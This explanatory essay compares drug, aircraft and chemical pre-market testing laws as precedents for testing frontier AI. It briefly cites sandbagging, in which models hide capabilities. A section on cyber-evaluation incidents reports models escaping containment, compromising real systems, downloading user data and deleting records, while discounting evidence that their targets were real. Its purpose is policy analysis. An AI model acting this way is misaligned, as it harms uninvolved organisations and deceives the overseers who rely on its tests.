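# Pre-market testing mandates for drugs, aircraft and chemicals as precedents for frontier AI

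## What the three testing regimes are and why they are cited for AI

A pre-market testing mandate is a legal duty to produce test evidence about a product before selling or releasing it. The best-known mandate in the United States covers new drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs under the Federal Aviation Act, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Since about 2023, scientists, executives and officials have cited such regimes, especially the FDA's, as models for a law that would require developers to test the most capable AI systems before release.

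The regimes differ in what happens once the agency has the evidence. Under approval regulation, the firm must wait for the agency's approval. Under a notification regime, the firm tells the agency what it plans and may go ahead after a set period unless the agency stops it. Both involve a file, a review period and an official who can object, but a product whose file the official has not had time to review can go on sale under notification and not under approval regulation.

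### From first filing to market

Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that Novartis sells as Gleevec, went through the drug regime unusually fast. Before giving it to patients, the company had to notify the FDA by filing an investigational new drug application with laboratory and animal results, then wait 30 days in case the agency objected. The first patient took the drug in June 1998. Novartis ran larger trials and in February 2001 sent the FDA a new drug application with the results. The FDA approved the drug about ten weeks later for patients at certain stages of chronic myeloid leukaemia. The approval covered only that use. To market the same molecule for a rare gastrointestinal tumour, Novartis had to submit separate trial evidence, and it won a second approval in 2002.

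Boeing applied in March 2003 for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, for what became the 787. Boeing and the FAA agreed on the certification basis, the list of requirements the design had to meet, and on how Boeing would show compliance with each one, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The aircraft first flew in December 2009. In August 2011 the FAA found that the design met the requirements and issued the certificate. A month later, All Nippon Airways took delivery of the first 787, part of an order for fifty it had placed in 2004. Under aviation law, a manufacturer can take orders for a design before it is certified, but an airline cannot carry passengers in the aircraft until it is.

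A new chemical's route to market is shorter. At least 90 days before making it commercially, the manufacturer must send the EPA a premanufacture notice with the chemical's structure, intended uses, expected volume, likely exposures and any health data the firm already has. The firm need not run a fixed set of tests first, and EPA scientists often estimate the hazards from similar chemicals that are better understood. Under the original 1976 act, production could start if the EPA had not acted by the end of the review period. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the EPA must make a finding before production can start. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production may begin. If it finds that the chemical may present such a risk, or that it lacks the information to judge, it must issue an order, which can restrict the chemical, require tests or forbid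 manufacture.

TSCA is therefore only loosely a "testing mandate". It requires manufacturers to submit existing evidence and lets the EPA demand more, and for its first forty years it was a notification regime.

### The disasters behind the statutes

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug previously taken as tablets or powder. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody at the company had checked whether the solvent was poisonous, although medical journals had already published studies showing that it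 was. The FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law* reports that 107 people died, many of them children, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* gives the number of deaths as 105.

Selling an untested poison as medicine broke no federal law. FDA officials could seize the product only because it was called an "elixir", which implied a solution in alcohol, and it contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine notes, the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists went through sales slips and knocked on doors, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

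A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the deaths pushed it through in 1938. The new act required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety, but they could sell a drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, according to the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's own history, describes the act as mandating pre-market approval, but in substance it required notification with proof of safety.

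Thalidomide exposed the weakness of that arrangement. When the pharmacologist Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960, seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewed every new drug application, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), and a missed deadline could put a drug on sale with no review. One of the first applications Kelsey received was for thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. At the end of the sixty days, Kelsey asked the applicant, the Merrell company, for better evidence, and kept refusing approval under constant pressure from the firm. By 1962 thalidomide was known to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The United States had 17 such births. Merrell had already distributed the drug to 1,200 American physicians without the FDA's knowledge, so requiring review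 only before sale had left much of the drug's earlier use uncontrolled.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. They required FDA approval before a drug could be sold, gave the agency 180 days for its review, and made manufacturers prove through well-controlled clinical studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. Under the 1938 law, thalidomide had stayed off the market because one reviewer was stubborn. The amendments made that protection less dependent on the reviewer, because a drug could no longer go on sale simply because the FDA had not acted on its application.

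Aviation's founding statute was a response to frequent crashes rather than a single disaster. After the First World War, stunt pilots and small operators flew surplus military aircraft that no authority had inspected, and fatal crashes were common. Leaders of the young industry asked for federal safety rules because they did not think commercial flying could grow without them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. In March 1927, the department issued its first type certificate, for the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane. Later crashes led to tighter oversight. In 1931, a wooden-winged Fokker airliner broke up over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and others, and the department grounded the type for inspection. A collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 killed 128 people and led to the Federal Aviation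 Act of 1958, which created what is now the FAA.

TSCA responded to a harm that developed more slowly. Polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs, are stable, fire-resistant oils that manufacturers had put into transformers and other electrical equipment since around 1930. Their stability also keeps them from breaking down in nature. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported finding them in wildlife, and in 1968 rice oil contaminated with PCBs poisoned well over a thousand people in Japan. Inspectors could not collect PCBs from rivers and body fat as the FDA had collected the elixir. In 1971 the White House Council on Environmental Quality called for a law to control such substances before they spread. Congress passed TSCA five years later. One section bans the manufacture of PCBs by name, and worry about other persistent chemicals shaped the requirement to notify the EPA of new chemicals.

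### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an AI approval scheme, defines frontier AI in nearly the same way and gives GPT-4, Claude 3 and the first Gemini as examples. None of the three would qualify now, so a fixed list of models in a statute would go out of date. Developers train such a model on a very large body of data, which produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A developer that publishes the weights cannot recall them, just as the makers of PCBs could not recall those chemicals.

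An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. To test capability, testers might have a model attack a simulated computer network and record how far it gets. To study its tendencies, they might give it a task that is easy to cheat on and count how often it cheats. In red-teaming, they try to get past the model's safeguards, for instance to extract instructions for a weapon. People compare these tests to drug trials because both produce evidence about a product before its release. But a drug trial measures a drug's effects on patients who have the disease it is meant to treat, whereas an evaluation samples only a few of the many ways people could use a general-purpose model.

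### What made approval workable for drugs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is the most careful treatment of the comparison. Its co-author Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. A reporting rule doesn't meet this definition. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government but gave it no veto power based on them. Aircraft certification meets the definition, but TSCA falls slightly short because the law sets no minimum of testing, even though the EPA can now block a chemical.

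Firms behave differently when a regulator can both require tests and block a launch. The regulator usually sets a higher standard for launch than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise might and follows the regulator's methods. Most of the cost comes from those tests, and little comes from the agency's decision. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will review its next drug.

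None of this works everywhere, and Carpenter and Ezell describe three conditions it depended on for drugs. The regulator could identify the product, because it reviews a molecule, and a molecule under study has its own legal status. It could identify the firms, because trials are expensive and a company must claim a molecule openly to patent it. The risks were also measurable. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have developed measurements and statistics for liver damage, so reviewers know where to look, and trials are often large enough to measure how frequently the harm occurs.

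Drug regulators can also observe testing, because trials take place in hospitals and clinics, and outside scientists and statisticians help to design and analyse them. Development and sale are hard to hide because insurers generally pay only for listed products from recognised providers, which enforces the rules about as well as inspectors would. Oversight is also easier because the number of drug firms is large but manageable, and physicians have professional standards of their own. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may need something like an oligopoly to be feasible, though they say there is no proof of this.

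Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Its leading developers are well known, and a big training run uses so much computing power that the data centre's owner could notice it. But anyone with access to a model's weights can change what it does, which makes it unclear what product is under review, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the probability of the worst harms. Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing rigorous testing and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They suggest that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, but they do not call it impossible.

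The list of conditions is weaker as an argument for waiting because several of them were partly products of regulation. The law created the special status of an investigational drug, and often also led firms to set up the compliance departments that let a regulator see what they are doing. The 1906 drug law gave the government no veto over ordinary drugs. Someone applying the same test in 1937 would have found much of it unmet for drugs, shortly before Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people. The conditions are more useful as a list of what the drafter of an AI statute would have to build, and drug regulators took most of a century to build theirs.

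### Who makes the comparison

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes growing calls at the start of 2023 for scrutiny of AI products before they reach the market. That year the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Congress that it should create an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for large-scale deployment of AI. *Certified Safe* instead takes the FAA as its main model and proposes that the regulator and developer draw up a certification basis while training is under way. It calls the FAA's process remarkably successful, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. But that figure predates the collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people, and it excludes the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

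A White House official drew the comparison in May 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software and limited the model to a handful of partner companies. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which future models that might create such vulnerabilities would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) dates the remark to 6 May and describes the plan as a vetting system against cyber risks. That is much narrower than what the FDA does, and the legal basis also differs, because the FDA's power to forbid a sale comes from an act of Congress.

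Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, argued on a podcast released on 6 October 2026 that AI should face at least the requirement that drugs do. Before selling a new drug, he said, a company must convince the FDA, at a cost of around a billion dollars. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the remarks in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), along with Hinton's guess that only a year or two remains before matters get much worse. Another Chinese outlet, 虎嗅网, reports in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators, and that it appealed to Hinton because developers would have to prove safety before release, whereas today they release first and watch what happens.

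Both men use "safe" more loosely than the FDA does. The agency approved imatinib, which has serious side effects, because its benefits outweighed its risks for people with a deadly leukaemia. It did not find the drug safe for everyone or for every use. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single group like this for whom to weigh benefits against risks.

Critics cite the FDA as a warning. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that paperwork favours large companies and that requiring a licence for tools that generate speech may be unconstitutional. It argues for voluntary testing instead.

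Testing in the United States is also voluntary. No federal law requires a developer to test a model for risk before releasing it, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal dated 4 December 2026, notes in arguing for such a law. Executive Order 14409 is not a statute, and the scheme from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a proposal. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, some of them before release. By May 2026 it had completed 40 evaluations, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, and had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Those companies take part voluntarily, and no act of Congress requires them to wait for CAISI's results before releasing a model.

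## Deciding which products and which stage the duty covers

A testing law has to define which products it covers and when in a product's life the duty to test begins. Either choice can leave large gaps, as when thalidomide was distributed to American doctors before approval.

### How the three regimes define their products

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a drug if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A product other than a food is also a drug if its maker intends it to affect the structure or workings of the body. The FDA infers intent largely from labels and advertising, so toothpaste is a drug if it is sold to prevent cavities but a cosmetic if it is sold only to whiten teeth. The approved label states the disease, the patients and the dose that the FDA has reviewed.

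Those limits bind the company more than the doctor. A doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has never reviewed (off-label use), but the company generally may not promote it for that purpose. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions by American office-based doctors were off-label, and that most of those had little scientific support. So even the strictest of the three regimes requires testing for only some of a product's uses and leaves the rest to the judgment of a licensed profession.

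The FAA approves a type design, meaning the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that define an aircraft. Every 787 built to the approved design relies on the same type certificate but also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Powered single-seat ultralights weighing less than 254 pounds need neither certificate. Weight is a crude guide to how much damage an aircraft can do, but it is easy to measure.

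For chemicals, the duty covers new substances, meaning those missing from the TSCA Inventory, the EPA's register of chemicals made or processed in the United States. The first Inventory took in about 62,000 substances already in commerce, with no safety review. Once a company has cleared review and started production, the EPA adds its chemical to the Inventory, and other firms can usually make it without filing their own notice. There are exemptions for lower-risk cases. A firm making no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which the EPA reviews in 30 days instead of 90, and many polymers need no advance filing.

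None of these definitions carries over easily to a frontier model. If the duty depended on intended use, developers could escape it by describing their products vaguely, and no large developer advertises a model for breaking into computer networks anyway. A model's weights are as exact a specification as an aircraft's drawings, but developers change them far more often, which raises the separate question of when a changed model needs new tests. A register could identify each model by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights. But any further training changes the hash, so a rule based on the Inventory would treat even a trivially adjusted model as a new product.

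Carpenter and Ezell also see the opposite problem, that a newly trained model might not count as new if it closely resembles an old one. They also point out that a regulator needs a stable product in order to accumulate evidence. A drug regulator can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but a regulator may learn little about other versions of a model from an incident involving one customer's altered version.

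The exemptions also transfer badly to AI. Low volume is a reasonable proxy for low exposure to a chemical, but a model's weights can be copied very easily, so one stolen or published copy may be enough to do the harm. If an AI law exempted every model already in use, as the first Inventory did for chemicals, it would leave out any dangerous model whose weights were already public.

### Compute, capability and size as triggers

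AI laws and proposals have mostly used three other criteria to decide which models to cover: the computing power used in training, what the model can do, and the size of its developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

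Training compute is easy to estimate. For most language models it is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers in the model's weights that are used for each token, and the tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released six months later, on a base model that used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24, less than a tenth as much, and the further training that produced R1 added comparatively little. Yet R1 scored 80% on a 2024 American school mathematics competition on which Llama had scored 23%.

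| Trigger | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations (EU) | Caught | Missed |
| More than 10^26 operations (California) | Missed | Missed |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | Caught | Probably missed |
| Score above 50% on the mathematics test (hypothetical) | Missed | Caught |

Both models are now far behind the frontier, and tests under a statute would measure more dangerous capabilities than school mathematics. But the example shows how quickly better training methods can weaken the link between compute and capability. The EU law allows for this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold. The Future of Life Institute, in its recommendations on the US Senate's AI roadmap, also called for thresholds that include training compute but are not limited to it.

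Compute still has the great advantage that a developer knows the figure before the model exists. Capability is closer to the hazard, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the law requires testing it. The result may also be wrong. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do, among the forms of misbehaviour developers should look for. Keeping the test secret, as with the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409, can make it harder to train a model for it, but also makes it harder for a developer to predict whether the law will apply.

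*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes covering a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the required tests. An absolute minimum would exclude harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would be penalized. The standard would adjust to progress without a new statute, though "substantially" would need a definition.

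Developer size is the easiest trigger to check but the least connected to danger. A size threshold spares small companies the paperwork and limits the duty to firms that can afford the tests, but a small firm can still train or modify a hazardous model. Regulators also need a way to identify the firms above the threshold. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires covered developers to register, whereas California has no such requirement.

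A drafter can avoid some of these trade-offs by using the tests in sequence. A training-compute threshold, set low enough to catch models like R1, would trigger only a short screening test, and the result would decide whether the full duty applied. But many harmless models would need screening, and the number would grow as computing became cheaper.

### Testing the model or the application

All these triggers are based on the assumption that the model is the right thing to test. The AI Now Institute's memo, drawn from a meeting of experts on the FDA and AI, argues that the FDA's approach fits best at a later stage, when the product is a specific application such as a tool for reading X-rays or screening job applicants. Testers then know who will use the product and for what, and can check both whether it works and whether it does harm. The memo describes listing every possible harm of a base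 model in advance as a potentially intractable problem. For base models, it suggests borrowing instead from the way financial regulators handle systemic risk, and it calls for documentation at minimum, so that people testing an application know what it is built on.

The memo also warns against using marketing as the trigger for AI regulation, as drug regulation does. The FDA's control depends on companies having to market drugs to physicians, and AI has no comparable step. A rule based on marketing could also raise free-speech objections in the United States, so the memo suggests that sale may be a better trigger. But a rule based on sale would miss models that developers give away or never offer to anyone.

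Application testing works well when the harm depends on the setting. An error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender may be unacceptable in a hospital, and testing the base model can't show whether it is acceptable in a given use. Application testing is much weaker for abilities that a model has before anyone builds an application on it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) argued that frontier models need guardrails in addition to industry-specific rules, because the models develop new capabilities unpredictably and are hard to make reliably safe. If a model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, it can do so through a chatbot, a coding tool or a criminal's own script. A regulator that examined only a medical application, such as an X-ray reader, would not discover that ability.

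Deployers may struggle to do the testing themselves. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that businesses deploying AI often have fewer resources than developers and are not in the best position to identify risks. Carpenter and Ezell add that deployers often lack access to the developer's proprietary information. AI Now's argument therefore supports application tests in addition to model tests. Hazards present wherever the weights are used still have to be tested at the model, by someone with full access to it.

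### What the regimes require before sale

All three regimes impose rules well before a product reaches a customer. The investigational new drug application is legally an exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. It contains the animal results, the trial plan, manufacturing details and the qualifications of the doctors involved. After the 30-day wait, the FDA can still stop a trial by imposing a "clinical hold". An ethics board must approve the plan, and participants must give informed consent. The sponsor has 15 days to report any serious, unexpected reaction suspected to come from the drug, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. Congress and the FDA put much of this system in place after the thalidomide disaster.

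A new aircraft needs an experimental certificate before its first test flight. The applicant tells the FAA the purpose of the flights, their number or duration, and their location. The FAA then sets operating limits, which normally keep the aircraft away from crowded areas and always forbid carrying paying passengers. In November 2010 an electrical fire broke out on a 787 test aircraft approaching Laredo, Texas. Everyone on board was there to work on the tests. The crew landed safely, and Boeing suspended test flights for about six weeks.

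TSCA imposes lighter requirements at this stage. A company may make a new chemical in small quantities for research without notifying the EPA or seeking its approval, provided that a technically qualified person supervises the work and the company warns those exposed of any risks. "Small" means no more than the research reasonably needs.

TSCA also reaches further than the other two because its main duty starts with commercial manufacture, which includes making a chemical for the company's own use. A substance that a plant makes only to turn into something else can need a premanufacture notice even if no customer receives it. This is the most useful of the three precedents for AI because frontier developers heavily use their own unreleased models.

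### Use inside the developer

Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. They put the equivalent period for GPT-4 at about six months. A duty that begins at release does not cover this period, and it never applies to a model that the developer uses only internally.

The internal version of a model can be riskier than the public one. Kwon and Casper describe companies using "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and giving internal systems access to private code and the ability to launch training runs. Outsiders see little of this, and a regulator may not know that an internal model exists, while a released model generates complaints, news stories and independent research. Carpenter and Ezell note that an unreleased model can be stolen and run, whereas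 drugs that fail in development mostly sit on a shelf and threaten nobody. They therefore ask whether some steps before release should need approval too, such as a large training run or the operation of a data centre that stores regulated models.

Existing laws partly cover AI systems used inside the companies that develop them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require covered developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to Delaney and colleagues, neither law sets a minimum standard for the developer's plan. Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines that word. Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use,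 while Delaney and colleagues find its application less clear. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have enforced its testing duty only on systems released outside the company.

Verification is also limited. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not directly require third-party evaluation, though the paper judges that developers have weak incentives to mislead. It also cites a voluntary exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models. Britain has no frontier AI statute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment.

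The proposal by annawang would work somewhat like the wait before a drug trial. A developer would file the hash of each checkpoint, a saved version of the model, with an auditor. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set period, initially ten days and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue during that period, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

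TSCA can exempt research and still cover most of the exposure to chemicals, because chemical companies do little research compared with production. In an AI company, writing code and running experiments for the next model is among the most consequential uses of the current one, so an exemption for "research" in the ordinary sense would remove much of the activity the rule was meant to cover. A narrower exemption, for work whose only purpose is to test the model's safety, would avoid this problem, but safety tests can themselves cause harm.

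### Tests that reached real systems

When testers have a model attack a practice network, they usually switch off the safeguards that the public version has. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models under test had gone on to attack real networks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covers four incidents involving four models, one of them an internal research model. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected, and they entered the systems of real organisations. In one incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures. Anthropic concluded in September that the models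 were also misaligned, because they pursued the task recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. It did not find that the models had tried to conceal their actions or had goals beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of behaviour this serious.

A release-based law is harder to apply to the OpenAI case. In July, models in an internal evaluation escaped an environment meant to keep them offline and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model never intended for release. Agents had first gained unauthorised internet access in May, during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had entered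 real systems during pre-deployment tests.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 122 runs of one exercise. In ten of them, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had deliberately allowed the models internet access. It found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that it had accepted the risk of such access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as capabilities grew.

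These cases strongly support safety conditions on hazardous tests. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and resumed them under new rules, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards must now keep the models offline by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state what is out of bounds, and monitor each run so that they can stop it. According to Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026), another firm's test agents targeted the live website of the research group Epoch AI in October, and Epoch AI then proposed informed consent before testing, monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. The law has required versions of all three in drug trials for decades, but they remain largely voluntary in AI testing.

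The case for also requiring permission is more mixed. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so a standing rule like TSCA's research conditions might have been enough. AISI's exercise is better evidence for a permit, because someone would have had to justify the internet access in advance. OpenAI had already tested its containment, and an official reviewing the application might well have approved it. Live monitoring would have helped more in that case, since OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

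Requiring permission for every run would be impractical, since Anthropic's first review alone covered about 141,000 runs. The FDA and FAA permit whole programmes of trials or flights rather than each one. An AI law could do the same for the riskiest tests, which combine a highly capable model, disabled safeguards and a possible route to the internet, and set standing conditions for the rest. Waiting for these permits could still leave too little time for the testing the law was meant to make safe. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, less time than a drug company waits to begin its first human trial.

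## Deciding who must prove what, and what happens if no one does

A testing law also has to settle who produces the evidence and what happens to a product if the review period ends without any. Congress settled both questions for chemicals in TSCA in 1976 and revised its answers in 2016, so the law's history shows how each approach worked in practice.

### How the EPA judges an untested chemical

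A company filing a premanufacture notice must include the test results it already holds and describe any others it knows of or could reasonably find. It needs to run new tests only if the EPA has separately required them. Section 5 of TSCA lets the agency extend the 90-day review by up to 90 days for good cause.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that, by the EPA's estimate, most of the notices companies filed had no test data of any kind and only about 15% included health or safety test data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or take more than a year, and a company that ran them might discover a hazard it would then have to disclose.

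To fill the gap, EPA scientists look for tested chemicals with a similar molecular structure, known as analogues. If the close analogues are toxic to fish, they assume the new chemical may be too. They then use the production volume and uses given in the notice to estimate how much of the chemical will reach workers, consumers and rivers. In 2005, only about a fifth of notices went on to a detailed review after this screening. The EPA dropped most of the others because it expected low toxicity or little exposure.

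The accuracy of these predictions depends on what is being predicted. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the EPA's models were highly accurate about how toxic a set of polymers was to rainbow trout, but wrong about the effect on algae in about a quarter of cases. EPA officials told GAO that the models tended to err towards false alarms, and that nobody had validated their overall accuracy for regulatory use. The exposure estimates could also become outdated, because after the review a company could raise production or find new uses without telling the EPA, unless the agency had written a rule for that chemical.

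An AI regulator could likewise predict what a new model can do from earlier models of similar size and training, and use those predictions to help decide which models to test first. But the predictions would be least reliable for abilities that no earlier model had, which are the ones a testing law most needs to catch.

### Needing evidence of risk before asking for it

Section 4 of the 1976 act let the EPA require tests only by writing a regulation, and only after finding that existing data were insufficient to judge a chemical's effects and that testing was necessary. The agency also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make it in substantial quantities and people or the environment would be substantially exposed to it.

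The EPA could not demand toxicity data until it had shown that a chemical might be toxic, which was hard to show without the data. A federal appeals court eased this requirement in 1988, in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*, by ruling that the agency needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting a risk. The EPA could instead justify testing on the basis of production and exposure, but this suited chemicals already in mass production better than chemicals that nobody had yet made. GAO found that by 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979.

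The EPA faced similar obstacles with new chemicals. If it lacked data, it could propose an order limiting production until the company supplied more. But it again had to make a finding about risk or exposure, and it had to propose the order at least 45 days before the review period ended. If the company filed a detailed objection, the order did not take effect and the EPA had to ask a court for an injunction. Many companies preferred to negotiate, and agreed to restrictions or to a pause in the review. If the EPA did nothing, the company could begin production when the period ended. The old text quoted in the notes to the U.S. Code required the agency to publish its reasons for not acting on some notices, but the company did not have to wait for those reasons before starting production.

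Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 amendments and later ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told senators in March 2026 that 80% of new chemicals between 1976 and 2016 had gone into commerce without a formal safety review (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). Sometimes the EPA was reasonably confident that the chemical was safe, and sometimes the 90 days had run out. Her figure is close to the share of notices that, according to GAO, the EPA dropped after an initial screening, so it is probably a better measure of how rarely the agency reached a formal decision than of how rarely its scientists looked at a chemical.

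### What the 2016 amendments changed

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which amended TSCA in 2016, ended production by default. The EPA can now make five findings on a notice, and only "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" lets production start without restrictions. The other four are that the chemical presents such a risk, that it may present one, that the agency lacks enough information to judge it, and that the company will make it in large amounts with substantial exposure. After any of these four, the agency must restrict or forbid the chemical as far as necessary, without considering the cost.

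If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay, but the company still has to wait for a decision. The refund is a questionable way to speed up reviews because it takes money from an office that is already behind.

Congress also changed section 4. The EPA can now require tests by issuing an order, without a full rulemaking. When it needs information to review a new chemical, it no longer has to show that the chemical may be dangerous before requiring the tests that could reveal the danger. The agency still has to decide to use this power.

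Most new chemicals now reach the market with restrictions. Richard Engler, a chemist who spent 17 years at the EPA and spoke for an industry coalition at the Senate hearing, said the EPA was restricting 85 to 90% of them. An order might require workers to wear respirators, or limit how much of the chemical a factory may release into water. The company may produce within those limits while it develops any data the EPA has required. An order binds only the company that filed the notice, so the EPA often adds a significant new use rule, which requires other firms to notify it before exceeding the same limits.

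Engler complained that a company cannot "test out" of a restriction unless its tests show that the chemical has low hazard, even if hardly anyone would be exposed to it. He was speaking for companies that want fewer restrictions, but if he is right, the law gives companies little reason to pay for tests when they expect much the same restriction whatever the results. The 2016 amendments put more of the burden of uncertainty on companies but did not always lead them to reduce it.

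Reviews also take far longer than Congress intended. GAO reported in 2023 that, among reviews completed from 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically met the 90-day period less than 10% of the time. The National Law Review reported 1,163 reviews in those years, and at least 53% of them took 181 days or more. Engler blamed poor submissions, limited resources, EPA errors and the agency's reading of the statute, and denied that missing data were the main cause. Freedhoff said that the EPA had never had the resources to meet its deadlines, and that the part administering TSCA had since lost about 40 of its roughly 360 staff.

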